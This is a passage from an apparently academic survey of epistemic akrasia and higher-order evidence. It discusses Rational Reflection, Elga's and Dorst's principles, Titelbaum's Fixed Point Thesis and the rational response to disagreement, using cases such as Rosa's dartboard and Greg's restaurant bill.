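Hawthorne and colleagues reply that this looser definition makes the boundary trivial. Suppose someone is more than 1/2 confident that a claim is true but unlikely. She then has less than 1/2 credence that it is true and *not* unlikely, so most of her credence that the claim is true goes to cases where it is unlikely. Everyone who is confident of an akratic conjunction therefore satisfies the definition. Hawthorne and colleagues doubt that such a feature can help to separate reasonable akratic people from unreasonable ones.

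### Gappy*

The looser definition also excludes some akratic people who are confident of each half of the pair but not of the conjunction. Suppose the pointer is again at 10, but the observer can now place it to within two positions, so she gives a credence of 1/5 to each position from 8 to 12. Let "Gappy*" be the claim that the pointer is at 8, 10, 12 or 14.

| Pointer at | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
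|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Gappy* true? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Rational credence in Gappy* | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

If the dart landed at 12, for example, she would leave open positions 10 to 14. Three of those five positions (10, 12 and 14) belong to Gappy*, so the rational credence in Gappy* would be 3/5.

Gappy* is true at three of the five positions she has left open, so she should be 3/5 confident of it. It is unlikely at 8, 9 and 11, so she should also be 3/5 confident that her evidence doesn't support it. But her evidence is misleading only at 8, where Gappy* is true but unlikely. At 10 and 12 it is true and likely, and at 9 and 11 it is false and unlikely. She can therefore be akratic about Gappy* while being 4/5 confident that her evidence about it isn't misleading.

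So if Hawthorne and colleagues have described the observer correctly, rational akrasia doesn't always require evidence that one expects to mislead. But the example depends on her credences being modest. As Horowitz's argument about Sam showed, a person's confidence that her evidence misleads her must be at least the sum of her confidence in the two halves, minus 1, so anyone who is very confident of both must expect her evidence to mislead her. For Gappy* the minimum is 3/5 + 3/5 − 1 = 1/5, which is exactly how confident the observer is that her evidence misleads her. For Sam, who was 0.9 confident of both halves, it was 0.8.

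This suggests that a better boundary is whether someone has a good reason to regard their evidence as misleading. Sam and Rosa both have to regard theirs that way, but only Rosa has a good reason to, which comes from what she knows about her eyes. Horowitz's own explanation is close to this, since she thinks people should take into account whether they already expect their evidence to point to the truth. This boundary also fits Gappy*, because an observer with modest credences hardly needs a reason to think herself misled.

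### Being akratic about something one knows

In the cases so far, the akratic person doesn't know the claim in question. Ring is false, and the observer can't rule out that the pointer is at 9, which would make both Gappy and Gappy* false. So perhaps akrasia is rational only about claims a person doesn't know.

Hawthorne and colleagues reject this too, and Rosa's case shows why. Let "Five" be the claim that the dart is at (3,3) or one of its neighbours. Rosa knows Five and should be certain of it. But if the dart were at (3,2), only two of the five points she ought to leave open, (3,2) and (3,3), would make Five true, so the rational credence in Five would be 2/5. The same holds for the other three neighbours. So Rosa should be certain of Five while being 4/5 confident that she ought to be only 2/5 confident of it.

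Their own example is three-dimensional, like locating a hovering fly by its sound to within a metre. The listener knows that the fly is inside a certain sphere of radius one metre. About 66% of the sphere's volume lies more than 0.7 metres from its centre. If the fly were anywhere in that outer crust, most of the places the listener ought to leave open would be outside the original sphere, and her rational credence that the fly is inside it would be below 1/2. So she knows that the fly is in the sphere, but she should also think that this is probably unlikely on her evidence. The effect is stronger in more dimensions, because a larger share of the volume can lie in such a crust.

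These results depend on a disputed view of evidence. Smithies's accessibility thesis implies that Rosa can't be justified both in being certain of Five and in thinking she ought not to be. Salow denies that a rational person can suspect she is wrong about what her evidence is, and Rosa suspects that. Someone who accepts either view should say that the case misdescribes her evidence.

### Matching one's credence to the rational one

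Even if Rosa is rational, there is a limit to how far a person's credences may depart from her opinions about what they should be. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, imagines a man who is certain that the rational credence in rain is 0.99 but whose own credence is 0.01. The man lists the storm clouds and the low air pressure, agrees that they make rain extremely likely, and then predicts a dry day. He is plainly unreasonable. If someone is certain exactly which credences she should have, she should have them.

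The difficulty is to extend this to people who are unsure which credences they should have. The obvious proposal uses credences held on a supposition. Rosa's credence in Ring on the supposition that the dart is not at (2,3) is 3/4, because three of the four remaining points belong to Ring. Call the complete set of someone's credences her credence function, and write C for the credence function of a rational person and R for any function that she thinks might be the rational one for her. The proposal is then:

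**Rational Reflection:** C(p | R is rational) = R(p)

In words, a person should adopt certain credences on the supposition that they are the rational ones. Her actual credence should therefore be the weighted average of the credences she thinks might be rational, as it was for the woman in the first section who was unsure whether the rational credence was 0.89 or 0.99.

Ring violates this principle. Rosa is 1/5 confident that the rational credence is 4/5 and 4/5 confident that it is 1/5, so the average is:

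1/5 × 4/5 + 4/5 × 1/5 = 8/25 = 0.32

Rosa's credence in Ring is 4/5. Rational Reflection fails when she supposes that the rational credence in Ring is 1/5. The principle requires her to be 1/5 confident of Ring on that supposition. But the supposition implies that the dart is at a neighbour, so she should be certain of Ring.

Elga argues, with a short proof, that the problem extends far beyond the clock and dartboard cases, because Rational Reflection rules out rational doubt about what is rational.

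1. Take any credence function R that a person thinks might be the rational one, and let p be the claim "R is rational".
2. On the supposition that R is rational, she must of course be certain that R is rational. So the left side of the principle is 1.
3. The right side must then be 1 too, which means that R itself gives a credence of 1 to the claim that R is rational.
4. This holds for every function she thinks might be rational. So she must be certain that rationality requires her to be certain which credences are rational.

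Yet people can surely be rational while unsure of this. Elga's example is a perfectly rational pilot who, like Aisha, learns that he is at risk of hypoxia. His air in fact stays normal, but until someone tells him so, he would be overconfident to be certain that his credences were perfect.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects to Elga and Christensen's use of the clock against Rational Reflection. McCutcheon argues that an ideal agent, as usually understood, makes random errors but not systematic ones. Rosa's case illustrates the objection. Suppose she makes 100 throws and always has the credences the case calls for. Each time, she is 4/5 confident that the dart is not at the middle of the five points she has left open, and each time it is there. She expects to be right about 80 times and is never right. If her eyes made random errors,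 the five points would sometimes not be centred on the dart, and she would do better.

This is a fair complaint about Dartboard as a description of eyesight. But Elga's proof makes no assumptions about eyesight, and it also applies to the pilot. One could save Rational Reflection only by saying that the pilot should be certain his credences are rational, which Elga calls desperate.

### Elga's repair

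Elga's alternative starts from an imaginary panel of experts. Suppose a woman is unsure whether the true expert on what to believe is Sherlock, Merlin or Cassandra. If she supposes that it is Sherlock, she shouldn't simply adopt his credences, because he may not know that he is the expert. She should adopt the credences he would have if he learned that he was.

**New Rational Reflection:** C(p | R is rational) = R(p | R is rational)

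Ring passes this test. Suppose that the rational credences for Rosa are those suited to a dart at (3,2). They are rational only if the dart is there, so on this supposition she should be certain of Ring. Now take the credences suited to (3,2) themselves. They include a credence of only 1/5 in Ring, but anyone who had them and learned that they were rational would also learn that the dart was at (3,2), and would become certain of Ring. The two sides of the principle are both 1. They are also both 1 for each of the other neighbours, and both 0 for (3,3). Averaging these gives Rosa's credence:

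4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 4/5

Elga can also explain why Rosa seems irrational at first. She resembles a man he calls Pangloss, who is 0.99 confident that the next round of Middle East peace talks will succeed, although he thinks he tends to be too optimistic about such things. Suppose Pangloss is sure that the rational credence is either 0.99 or 0.66, and thinks each equally likely. His own credence of 0.99 is then the average of his credences on these two suppositions. Since neither can be more than 1, both must be at least 0.98. So he is at least 0.98 confident of success even on the supposition that the evidence makes it only 0.66 likely, and nothing he knows could justify this. Rosa's credence in Ring also stays high on the supposition that the rational one is low, but in her case the supposition proves that Ring is true.

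*Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) shows that New Rational Reflection, which seems hard to deny, forbids little. Imagine two flatterers, Sybil and Phan, who know that exactly one of them has rational credences. Each is 0.9 confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil supposes that Phan is the rational one, she becomes certain that he is, just as Phan would if he learned it. They also agree on the supposition that Sybil is the rational one, so neither of them violates the principle.

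Suppose Sybil is in fact the rational one, though she is 0.9 confident that Phan is. If he is, the rational credences are his, and he is 0.9 confident that he is *not* the rational one. So Sybil is 0.9 confident in the claim "Phan is the rational one, and we should be very confident that he isn't." Dorst thinks this looks as akratic as anything could, and it is hard to disagree.

Sybil's attitudes have almost the same structure as Rosa's. Each is confident of a claim, and each thinks that the rational credence in it is low if it is true and high if it is false. So a principle based only on a person's credence in a claim and her opinions about the rational credence in that claim can hardly allow Rosa's state while forbidding Sybil's. They differ in their reasons. Rosa knows how her eyes work, but Sybil's story gives no reason why the rational person should be so confident that somebody else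 is rational.

### Dorst's weaker form of trust

A principle stricter than Elga's would have to forbid Sybil's state and still allow ordinary doubt about what is rational. Dorst, in *Evidence*, proposes one and begins by asking why Rational Reflection went wrong. To learn that the rational credence in a claim is *exactly* 0.6 may be to learn that it is lower than one expected. If rational credences tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones, this counts against the claim, and one's credence may have to fall below 0.6. But to learn that the rational credence is *at least* 0.6 can never be bad news of this kind. This leads to a principle about minimum values:

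**Simple Trust:** C(p | the rational credence in p is at least x) ≥ x

Applied to not-p, the principle also implies that a person's credence in p should be at most x on the supposition that the rational credence in p is at most x.

This allows plain uncertainty about the rational credence. Dorst gives the example of his own confidence in the thesis of his 2018 paper, that epistemic akrasia can be rational. He has good arguments for it, but he has often been too confident of his theses before. Suppose that he should be 0.7 confident of this one, and knows that the rational credence is either 0.7 or 0.6. His credences are divided as follows.

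| | Thesis true | Thesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Rational credence is 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Rational credence is 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The first column adds up to 0.7, his credence in the thesis. The first row adds up to 0.75, so he is 0.75 confident that the rational credence is 0.7 and 0.25 confident that it is 0.6, which would make him slightly overconfident. If he supposes that the rational credence is at least 0.7, his credence in the thesis is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8, which is above 0.7. If he supposes that it is at most 0.6, his credence is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, which is below 0.6. His state of mind therefore satisfies Simple Trust. It violates Rational Reflection because his average estimate of the rational credence is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675, while his credence is 0.7.

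Dorst argues that taking disagreement seriously requires leaving room for this sort of doubt. Suppose two judges hear the same case, and each knows that the other has the same evidence and no other way of finding out the truth. If one of them were certain what the evidence supported, she could learn nothing about the defendant from her colleague's different opinion, and would have to ignore it. Since she shouldn't ignore it, she shouldn't be certain. But her new doubts about what the evidence supports needn't change her verdict unless her view of the defendant depends on her view of what the evidence supports, a connection that Simple Trust provides.

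### The limit on akratic confidence

Simple Trust sets a precise limit on how akratic a person can be. Suppose she has credence q that the rational credence in p is at most x.

1. Her credence in p comes partly from the cases where the rational credence is at most x, and partly from the rest.
2. The first group of cases has q of her credence. On the supposition that one of them obtains, she should be at most x confident of p, by the mirror image of Simple Trust. So this group contributes at most xq.
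3. The remaining cases have 1 − q of her credence. Even if p is true in all of them, they contribute at most 1 − q.
4. So her credence in p should be at most xq + (1 − q).

For Rosa, x is 1/5 and q is 4/5, so her credence of 0.8 in Ring is far above the limit of 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36. Sam is 0.9 confident that his evidence supports Lucy's innocence. Even if that means only that the rational credence in her guilt is at most 0.5, his own credence in it should be no higher than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55.

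The limit also applies to self-doubt. Someone who is 0.9 confident of p can doubt, only to a limited degree, that this confidence is rational.

| Possible opinion about the rational credence in p | Greatest credence she may have in it |
|---|---|
| It is at most 0.8 | 0.50 |
| It is at most 0.5 | 0.20 |
| It is at most 0.1 | 0.11 |

She can think it as likely as not that she is somewhat overconfident, but she can't think it likely that her evidence is neutral or points the other way. Dorst proves that Simple Trust yields no tighter limit than this. The woman who was unsure between 0.89 and 0.99 can also be akratic in her outright beliefs without exceeding the limit, since her credence is 0.9 and her limit is 0.801 + 0.1 = 0.901.

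### Simple Trust or Rosa

Simple Trust rules out Sybil's state, as Dorst wants, but it also rules out Rosa's. If the rational credence in Ring is at least 4/5, then the dart is at (3,3) and Ring is false. Rosa's credence in Ring on that supposition should therefore be 0, but Simple Trust requires it to be at least 4/5. So we must either give up Simple Trust as a universal principle or deny that Rosa's credences are rational.

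Dorst supports the principle by considering what evidence must do to be a guide. A walker needs a map to make use of what she learns along the way, and a compass that reliably points north. Similarly, a person should revise her credences on new information as the rational credences would be revised, and should be able to treat a high rational credence as a sign of truth. Dorst shows that these two conditions together are equivalent to an extended form of Simple Trust that also covers credences held on suppositions. Rosa's evidence about Ring fails as a compass, because if she learned that the rational credence in Ring was high, she should conclude that Ring was false.

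He also argues that people should always prefer to use free evidence if, and only if, they satisfy the extended principle. Rosa's case shows how odd the alternative would be. Suppose a friend offers to bet on her behalf, at even odds, for or against Ring, whichever her evidence favours. If the dart is at (3,3), he bets on Ring and loses. If it is at a neighbour, he bets against Ring and also loses. She knows he will lose at every point she has left open, so she should turn down the offer to have her evidence guide her bets.

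A defender of Rosa can accept all this and reply that it is the right advice about Ring. Someone chose this claim because her evidence about it is misleading. She knows that it is misleading, so it would be foolish of her to follow that evidence.

The deeper disagreement is about Five, the claim Rosa knows to be true. Simple Trust implies that if a person ought to be certain of something, she ought to be certain that she ought to be. Otherwise she would give some credence to the rational credence being lower, and on that supposition she would have to be less than certain. But someone who is certain of a claim remains certain of it on any supposition to which she gives some credence. Dorst accepts this consequence and admits that it is controversial. On the view of evidence behind Dartboard it is false, because Rosa's eyes can make her certain of Five without making her certain that they have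 done so.

Whether Rosa is a counterexample to Simple Trust depends mainly on whether seeing can give people certainties that they can't recognise as justified. Anyone who denies that it can should reject the description of Rosa before considering Ring. Those who accept it might keep Simple Trust as a rule for people who, like Sam and Pangloss, have no special reason to expect the rational credence to be high when a claim is false. Christensen believes that even moderate principles, which forbid some akratic states and allow others, have counterexamples. One of his involves a philosophy student who is judging logical arguments and has good reason to think he is drugged.

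## False advice about rationality: Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis

Nina knows that a coin is fair and that no toss affects any other. It has just landed heads ten times in a row. Rationality requires her to believe that heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, and she does. Then her statistics teacher, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that rationality forbids this belief because tails is overdue.

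Unlike Rosa at the dartboard, Nina knows exactly what her evidence is, and the teacher has misled her only about what it requires. A student may rationally believe many false things that a good teacher tells her, such as the wrong date for a battle, but Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that Nina may not rationally believe what her teacher told her. His Fixed Point Thesis is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality", and he derives it from the enkratic requirement.

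### The proof

Titelbaum's version of the requirement, the Akratic Principle, is that no situation rationally permits an overall state that includes both an attitude and the belief that one's current situation rationally forbids that attitude. A person's overall state is all of her beliefs, disbeliefs, suspended judgments and intentions at one time. Her situation is whatever helps determine which of these are rational for her. It may be only her evidence, or it may also include other things, such as her past beliefs.

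A situation permits an overall state if that state has no rational flaw. The situation permits a single attitude if at least one permitted state includes that attitude, requires it if every permitted state includes it, and forbids it if none do. Titelbaum uses these terms only to evaluate states of mind, not to blame people or tell them what to do next.

Now suppose that Nina's situation requires her belief about the coin and also permits her to accept her teacher's advice.

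1. Since she may accept the advice, at least one permitted state includes the belief that rationality forbids her belief about the coin.
2. Since her situation requires her belief about the coin, every permitted state includes that belief, and so this one does too.
3. This permitted state therefore includes her belief about the coin together with the belief that rationality forbids it.
4. But the Akratic Principle says that no situation permits such a state.

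So if her situation requires the belief about the coin, it never permitted her to accept the advice. Titelbaum calls this result the Special Case Thesis. The proof uses no assumptions about evidence or teachers. It uses a principle about which attitudes can rationally be combined to rule out one particular belief, however good the teacher's credentials are.

Field observes that anyone who is sure that people can be rationally misled about rationality may instead take the proof as a reason to reject the Akratic Principle.

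Two-standard philosophers can reply that Nina's evidence requires her belief about the coin, while the Akratic Principle is only about coherence. This reply works for mistakes about evidence, but probably not for mistakes about coherence. Titelbaum allows the "attitude" in the proof to be a combination of attitudes, so one can run the proof in terms of coherence. It then shows that nobody can coherently believe that coherence forbids a combination that it in fact requires. In *Return to Reason* (2019), his reply to critics, Titelbaum argues that distinguishing the two standards doesn't necessarily avoid his conclusion, and neither does distinguishing ideal from everyday rationality, or the rational from the reasonable.

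### Which mistakes the thesis covers

The Fixed Point Thesis applies only to claims about rationality whose truth or falsity a person could in principle discover by reflection alone. It does not cover Titelbaum's example of someone who misreads Frank's handwriting on a napkin and so wrongly believes that Frank wrote down a requirement of rationality.

To make the limit precise, Titelbaum imagines a function that takes each possible situation to the set of overall states rationally permitted in it. The thesis forbids false beliefs about this function, but not false beliefs about which situation one is in. If a friend tricks Nina into thinking the coin is weighted towards tails, she may rationally expect tails without making any mistake about rationality. Titelbaum also sets aside people who have forgotten something relevant or who don't notice one of their own beliefs. He treats Williamson's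 unmarked clock, on which Rosa's dartboard is based, as a case of not knowing one's situation, so he doesn't count it against the Akratic Principle.

The thesis only requires people to avoid false opinions about rationality, not to have opinions about it. It also doesn't automatically apply to other notions, such as having a reason. In a well-known example from Bernard Williams, a man is about to drink a glass of petrol that he takes to be gin. On Williams's view, the man has a reason not to drink it, but he has no reason to believe that he does. A version of the Akratic Principle about reasons may therefore be false. If it is, Titelbaum's argument can't show that people never have good reason for false beliefs about their reasons.

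Even with these limits, the thesis applies widely. If a set of figures entails a certain total, rationality seems to require anyone who considers the question to believe that total. Someone who thinks the figures support a different total is wrong about what rationality requires. Titelbaum leaves room for the view that a situation requires a belief only when the connection between the situation and the belief is obvious or accessible enough, which would excuse people who get very hard sums wrong. He adds that, on this view, whenever a requirement applies, the person has what she needs to recognise it. This seems true of Nina before her lesson, since a little thought about independent tosses would give her the answer. It is less clear that she can still rely on that reasoning once an expert has told her it is wrong.

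### Extending the proof to other mistakes

The Special Case Thesis covers only the mistake of believing that one's current situation forbids an attitude that it in fact requires. To reach the full Fixed Point Thesis, Titelbaum has to include other kinds of mistake and mistakes about situations other than one's own.

Suppose the teacher tells Nina that rationality *requires* her to believe that tails is more likely, when in fact it forbids this belief. Titelbaum argues that any well-motivated theory that let her accept this claim would also let her make the mistake the proof excludes. In *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat*, Skipper gets the same result more directly by adding the ban on lacking an attitude that one thinks rationality requires. If Nina may accept the teacher's claim, some permitted state includes it. That state can't also include the belief that tails is more likely,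 because her situation forbids it. So in that state she lacks a belief she thinks rationality requires, which the added ban rules out.

Neither argument rules out a milder mistake. If the teacher says only that Nina *may* believe that tails is more likely, she can agree, keep her own belief about the coin and not be akratic in either way. Titelbaum answers that more of whatever makes a mild mistake rational would make an extreme one rational. If one teacher can persuade her that the belief is optional, a hundred could persuade her that it is compulsory. This is plausible, but it is an additional premise. A critic could say that the mild mistake is rationally permissible precisely because it doesn't lead to akrasia.

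Mistakes about other situations matter more, because Nina has an obvious defence. The proof rests on the assumption that her situation still requires her belief about the coin after the teacher has spoken. If the advice defeats the belief, as many conciliatory philosophers would say, it has changed her situation. She then ought not to hold the belief, and she can accept this and drop it without akrasia. Titelbaum gives the name "top-down" to views of this kind, on which evidence about what is rational can change what is rational.

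He replies that the teacher told her ten heads in a row had ruled out her belief from the start, not only once the teacher mentioned it. If Nina accepts this, she has a false belief about what her situation required a minute ago, even if she is right about what it requires now. Titelbaum therefore needs to show that mistakes about what other situations require are irrational too.

### Rules that undermine one another

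Titelbaum starts with the simple rule that if someone tells you something, you may and should believe it. Suppose someone tells Nina that rationality forbids believing anything on the basis of testimony. By the rule, she may believe this. But she learned it from testimony, so she must conclude that rationality forbids her to believe it, and she becomes akratic. So if the Akratic Principle is true, the rule is false. Limiting the rule to trustworthy people doesn't help, because a trustworthy person might say the same thing.

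Some philosophers would repair the rule by exempting testimony that contradicts it. Titelbaum shows that this is not enough, because several rules can together produce a result that none would produce alone. Suppose each rule exempts only claims that contradict that rule. Nina can see that she has hands, and someone trustworthy tells her, "Either rationality forbids believing testimony, or you have no hands."

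1. She may believe this sentence, because it doesn't contradict the rule about testimony.
2. She may believe that she has hands, because she can see them.
3. She may draw the conclusion that follows from these two beliefs, which is that rationality forbids believing testimony.
4. But she believes the sentence about her hands on the basis of testimony, so she must now think that rationality forbids her to believe it.

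His remedy is for every rule to exempt any claim that contradicts a truth about rationality discoverable by reflection. Testimony could then never make it rational to believe a falsehood about what any situation requires, so Nina could not rationally accept what her teacher says about the previous minute.

A narrower exemption, covering only false claims about what a person's *current* situation requires, would also prevent her akrasia. Titelbaum admits this but calls the proposal "egregiously ad hoc", because something has to explain why testimony can't outweigh the truth about one's current situation. He thinks the most obvious explanation is that everyone has justification, available by reflection, for the truth about what her situation requires, and that experience can never outweigh it, though the teacher's testimony may count for something. Nina can reflect on what ten heads in a row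 would require of her friend, or of herself yesterday, just as well as on what they require of her now, so the explanation extends to every situation.

Titelbaum does not prove this last step. He claims only that every plausible explanation he could think of extends in this way. The full Fixed Point Thesis is therefore less secure than the Special Case Thesis, which follows from the Akratic Principle alone.

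### Skipper on Mary and her son

Skipper accepts the proof but tries to block its extension to other situations, so that people can accept both the enkratic requirement and higher-order defeat. In his example, Mary rationally believes that her son Peter is a brilliant pianist. She then reads a study showing that most parents overrate their children's talents. Her assessment was unbiased, but it seems she should now give up her belief and think her evidence never justified it.

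Mary is then mistaken about what was rational for her before she read the study. But reading it put her in a new situation, in which her belief is defeated, so she is right to think that she shouldn't hold it now. She is never akratic or wrong about what is rational in her current situation.

Titelbaum would find it arbitrary to let Mary be rationally mistaken about this morning but not about this afternoon. Skipper distinguishes two ways of understanding this complaint. First, it may be about the justification that a person can *acquire*. It would be odd if some claims about rationality were immune to misleading evidence merely because they concerned one's own situation. But the enkratic requirement doesn't make any claim immune. Mary could get misleading evidence about the situation she was in this morning, and getting it moved her into a different one. Similarly, nobody can notice that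 she is asleep at the moment she falls asleep, but people can still collect evidence about sleep.

The complaint may instead be about the justification that a person *has* in a given situation. Skipper then has to explain why misleading evidence can outweigh Mary's reflective justification about this morning but not about this afternoon. He answers that Titelbaum's own proof commits everyone who accepts the enkratic requirement to the claim about this afternoon, and that the story of the study explains the claim about this morning.

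His first answer is convincing, but the second leaves something unexplained. Suppose a respected psychologist wrongly tells Mary that parents who have read the study should go on thinking as highly of their children as before. Either it is irrational for her to believe him, or his testimony makes it rational again for her to think Peter brilliant, so that what he said is true of her. Skipper needs one of these to hold in every such case. The enkratic requirement guarantees that one will, but doesn't explain how. Titelbaum does offer an explanation, though it depends on a kind of justification that experience can't defeat.

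### Can experience never outweigh reflection?

Field doubts that people have such justification. If Titelbaum is making a factual claim about everyone, one would expect him to look at people's actual situations, since reflection alone could hardly establish it. If he is making a claim about the concept of a rational requirement, he needs to explain why that concept guarantees everyone such justification. Most recent defenders of justification by pure reflection think that experience can defeat it.

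The requirements of rationality may be open to doubt even if the basic laws of logic are too obvious to doubt. Field points out that it is hard to say how laws of logic translate into requirements on belief. If the requirements also depend on the details of a person's situation, they will be less obvious than logic. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person should believe that her lottery ticket will lose, and whether she should believe everything that follows from her beliefs. It would be surprising if they all had unbeatable justification for the right answers.

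Titelbaum could reply that people often have justification they fail to use, so disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that they lack it. *Return to Reason* also dismisses complaints about people who can't "figure out" what is rational. And he doesn't need to show independently that the justification exists, because he infers it as the best explanation of why the Akratic Principle holds. But the inference then depends on the principle, and someone who was already unsure of the principle will find it harder to accept once she sees what it takes to explain it. Field's objection doesn't affect the four-step proof, which doesn't mention this kind of justification.

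Field also imagines two people whose ordinary beliefs are all as rationality requires. One has no opinion about what rationality requires. The other has false opinions about it but doesn't act on them. Field asks why the second person should count as less rational than the first. The question is directed at Littlejohn, who defends the Fixed Point Thesis by treating rationality as competence in handling reasons. Skilled people often have false beliefs about what their skill requires. For example, a good cricketer might be wrong about how she judges a catch and still catch the ball.

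Titelbaum can answer that the second person is akratic and the first is not. The comparison with skill is also imperfect, because a belief about rationality can itself be rational or irrational, whereas a cricketer's theory of catching is not itself a catch. But this shows only that such a belief, like any other, can be irrational, not that it must be irrational whenever it is false.

### Certainty about logic

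Titelbaum tries to make the thesis less surprising by comparing it with logical omniscience, the requirement that people be certain of all logical truths. Many formal theories of credence include this requirement, and critics find it absurd. The philosopher Daniel Garber thought that failing to know the smallest prime above one million was no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

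But the demand is hard to avoid. It would be very odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. This suggests that a person should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. In standard logic, every claim entails every logical truth, so she should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else.

Dropping the demand also causes a problem. Suppose a theory allows a woman to be only 0.9 confident that if all humans are mortal, then the human Socrates is mortal. It will then allow her to be 0.9 confident that all humans are mortal but only 0.8 confident that Socrates is. By permitting doubt about a logical truth, the theory permits bad reasoning about Socrates. Titelbaum concludes that dropping a requirement on what people believe about particular claims often means dropping a requirement on how they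 reason, and vice versa. He thinks a requirement and the sentence that states it are linked in the same way, so if Nina could rationally deny that her evidence requires a certain belief, then it wouldn't require it.

He offers two ways to make logical omniscience less demanding: limiting it to logical truths that a person has some attitude towards, and limiting it to those that are obvious enough to her. Talbott (2016) proposes a principle meant to cover the various bans on akrasia, and responds to Titelbaum's argument that these bans commit us to rational certainty about some claims in epistemology.

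The comparison supports the thesis only up to a point. The woman's doubt about logic is directly reflected in her credences about Socrates, but a person can have a false theory of rationality and still reason well about everything else, as Field's second person does. In a more recent essay, "The Logical Firmament", Titelbaum asks what someone is missing when she understands the basic operations of logic but doesn't know some complex logical truth. He discusses how a calculation resembles an experiment and applies his account to doubts about one's own deductive reasoning. If the resemblance is close, should evidence that one calculated badly count the way evidence of a faulty instrument does?

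### Greg, Ben and the restaurant bill

Titelbaum's most controversial conclusion is about disagreement. Greg and Ben are equally good at arithmetic, and both know it. They are dining with four friends, and the bill is £270. They want to add a 20% tip and divide the total equally among all six people. Greg correctly works out that each person owes £54. Ben makes a mistake and gets £56, and then they compare answers.

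According to the view Titelbaum calls Split the Difference, Greg should now suspend judgment. Titelbaum instead defends the Right Reasons view. On that view, Greg would make a rational mistake if he gave up his answer, because he believed what the figures required. Ben should change his answer, because the figures never supported it. Andersen therefore counts Titelbaum among the steadfast philosophers.

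The Fixed Point Thesis doesn't lead directly to this view, because Greg could avoid any false belief about rationality by suspending judgment both about the bill and about what the figures support. To close the gap, Titelbaum imagines more and more opponents. If Greg should suspend judgment when a hundred expert mathematicians disagree with him, it seems that he should believe them when a thousand do. But they tell him that the figures never supported £54. If he believed that, he would be wrong about what his original evidence required, which the Fixed Point Thesis forbids. So even a thousand experts can't rationally persuade him. Since they differ only in degree from Ben, a single friend as able as Greg, Titelbaum concludes that Greg shouldn't give way to Ben either.

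A conciliatory philosopher could say that experts may bring Greg to suspend judgment but never to accept their answer. This is consistent with the Fixed Point Thesis, but the position is awkward, because his reason to doubt himself when a hundred mathematicians disagree with him is surely stronger when a thousand do. Many people will find it easier to believe that a thousand mathematicians could rationally persuade Greg and that the thesis is therefore false. Titelbaum himself says it feels "preposterous" to deny that they could, and he thinks this is the best objection to his view.

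He answers that we overgeneralise from ordinary cases, in which it is sensible to believe what experts tell us. The argument about testimony is supposed to show why this cannot be sensible when the experts are wrong about rationality. He also allows that the mathematicians might reduce Greg's justification, as long as they never turn his total evidence against £54.

Titelbaum adds that conciliatory philosophers need the Akratic Principle themselves. Without it, he thinks, they can't object if Greg agrees with the experts that his reasoning was bad but still believes that he owes £54. But they could still object that Greg's calculation is probably wrong and therefore a poor guide to the answer, as Christensen says of Aisha the pilot's calculation.

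### How Greg can tell that he is right

People who hear about the Right Reasons view often ask how Greg is supposed to know that he, and not Ben, did the sum correctly. Titelbaum replies that the view is conditional and covers only what someone should do *if* he drew the right conclusion. Similarly, a rule that you ought to leave by ten if you ought to catch the noon flight isn't faulty just because it leaves open whether you ought to catch the flight. If Ben wrongly thinks that he is the one who should stand firm, this is a further result of his slip, not a defect in the view. Titelbaum adds that after Ben has spoken, Greg still has the facts he needed to do the sum.

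Christensen's objection to dismissing evidence of one's own errors is harder to answer. Skipper explains it with Mary's case. If she ignores the study, she must take it to be misleading about her, which it is only if her opinion of Peter was unbiased. So she relies on the judgment that the study gives her reason to doubt. This is like dismissing evidence simply because it goes against what one already thinks. Christensen admits it isn't obvious exactly how she begs the question, but it seems clear that she does.

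Titelbaum can say that Greg doesn't dismiss Ben's answer just because it differs from his own. Greg has the figures, and they show that Ben is wrong. This is a good reply if Greg's grasp of the figures is as trustworthy after Ben disagrees as it was before. But the disagreement puts the reliability of that grasp in doubt, and Titelbaum accepts that the two sides disagree about whether the new evidence defeats the old. He says the same applies to pilots at risk of hypoxia. On his view, Aisha would make a rational mistake if she gave up her correct belief about her fuel, which is harder to accept than the same verdict about a restaurant bill.

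Elga objects that the Right Reasons view lets Greg conclude from the disagreement that Ben is, to some extent, the worse judge of the matter. Titelbaum cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly's reply that this objection works only against a view on which both men should stand firm. Kelly's reply does show that the Right Reasons view doesn't endorse Ben's confidence. It is less clear that the reply prevents Greg from bootstrapping, as Sam did over his ten thefts, if he and Ben dine together every week.

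For readers who can't accept that Greg should stand firm, but want to keep the Akratic Principle, Titelbaum suggests that Greg faces a dilemma. Perhaps his state of mind is flawed whether or not he concedes anything to the experts. Christensen, too, thinks that disagreements with equally able people create dilemmas. This is compatible with the Fixed Point Thesis, which doesn't imply that every situation permits a flawless state of mind. It is even compatible with the Right Reasons view, which implies that giving up £54 would be a mistake but not that keeping it would be faultless. But if Greg does face a dilemma, neither view settles what he should do. He would have to decide which fault is worse, and Titelbaum gives no rule for that.

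Titelbaum returns to disagreement in *Return to Reason*, where he answers the suggestion that misleading higher-order evidence creates dilemmas and modifies his steadfast view. He now accepts that there may be cases in which a disagreement should change someone's opinion about the subject but not her opinion about what is rational. This could happen if the same evidence permits more than one reasonable conclusion, as he and Matthew Kopec argue it sometimes does. Suppose two historians disagree about who wrote a letter, and each sees that the other has reasoned well. Each might become less sure who wrote it while still thinking that her original opinion was rational. In "Disagreement and Permissiveness" (2025), he distinguishes three types of disagreement and considers what part people's standards for assessing evidence play in each. None of this gives Greg an easy compromise, because the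 figures on a restaurant bill support only one answer.

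## The persuasive teacher: Weatherson's normative externalism

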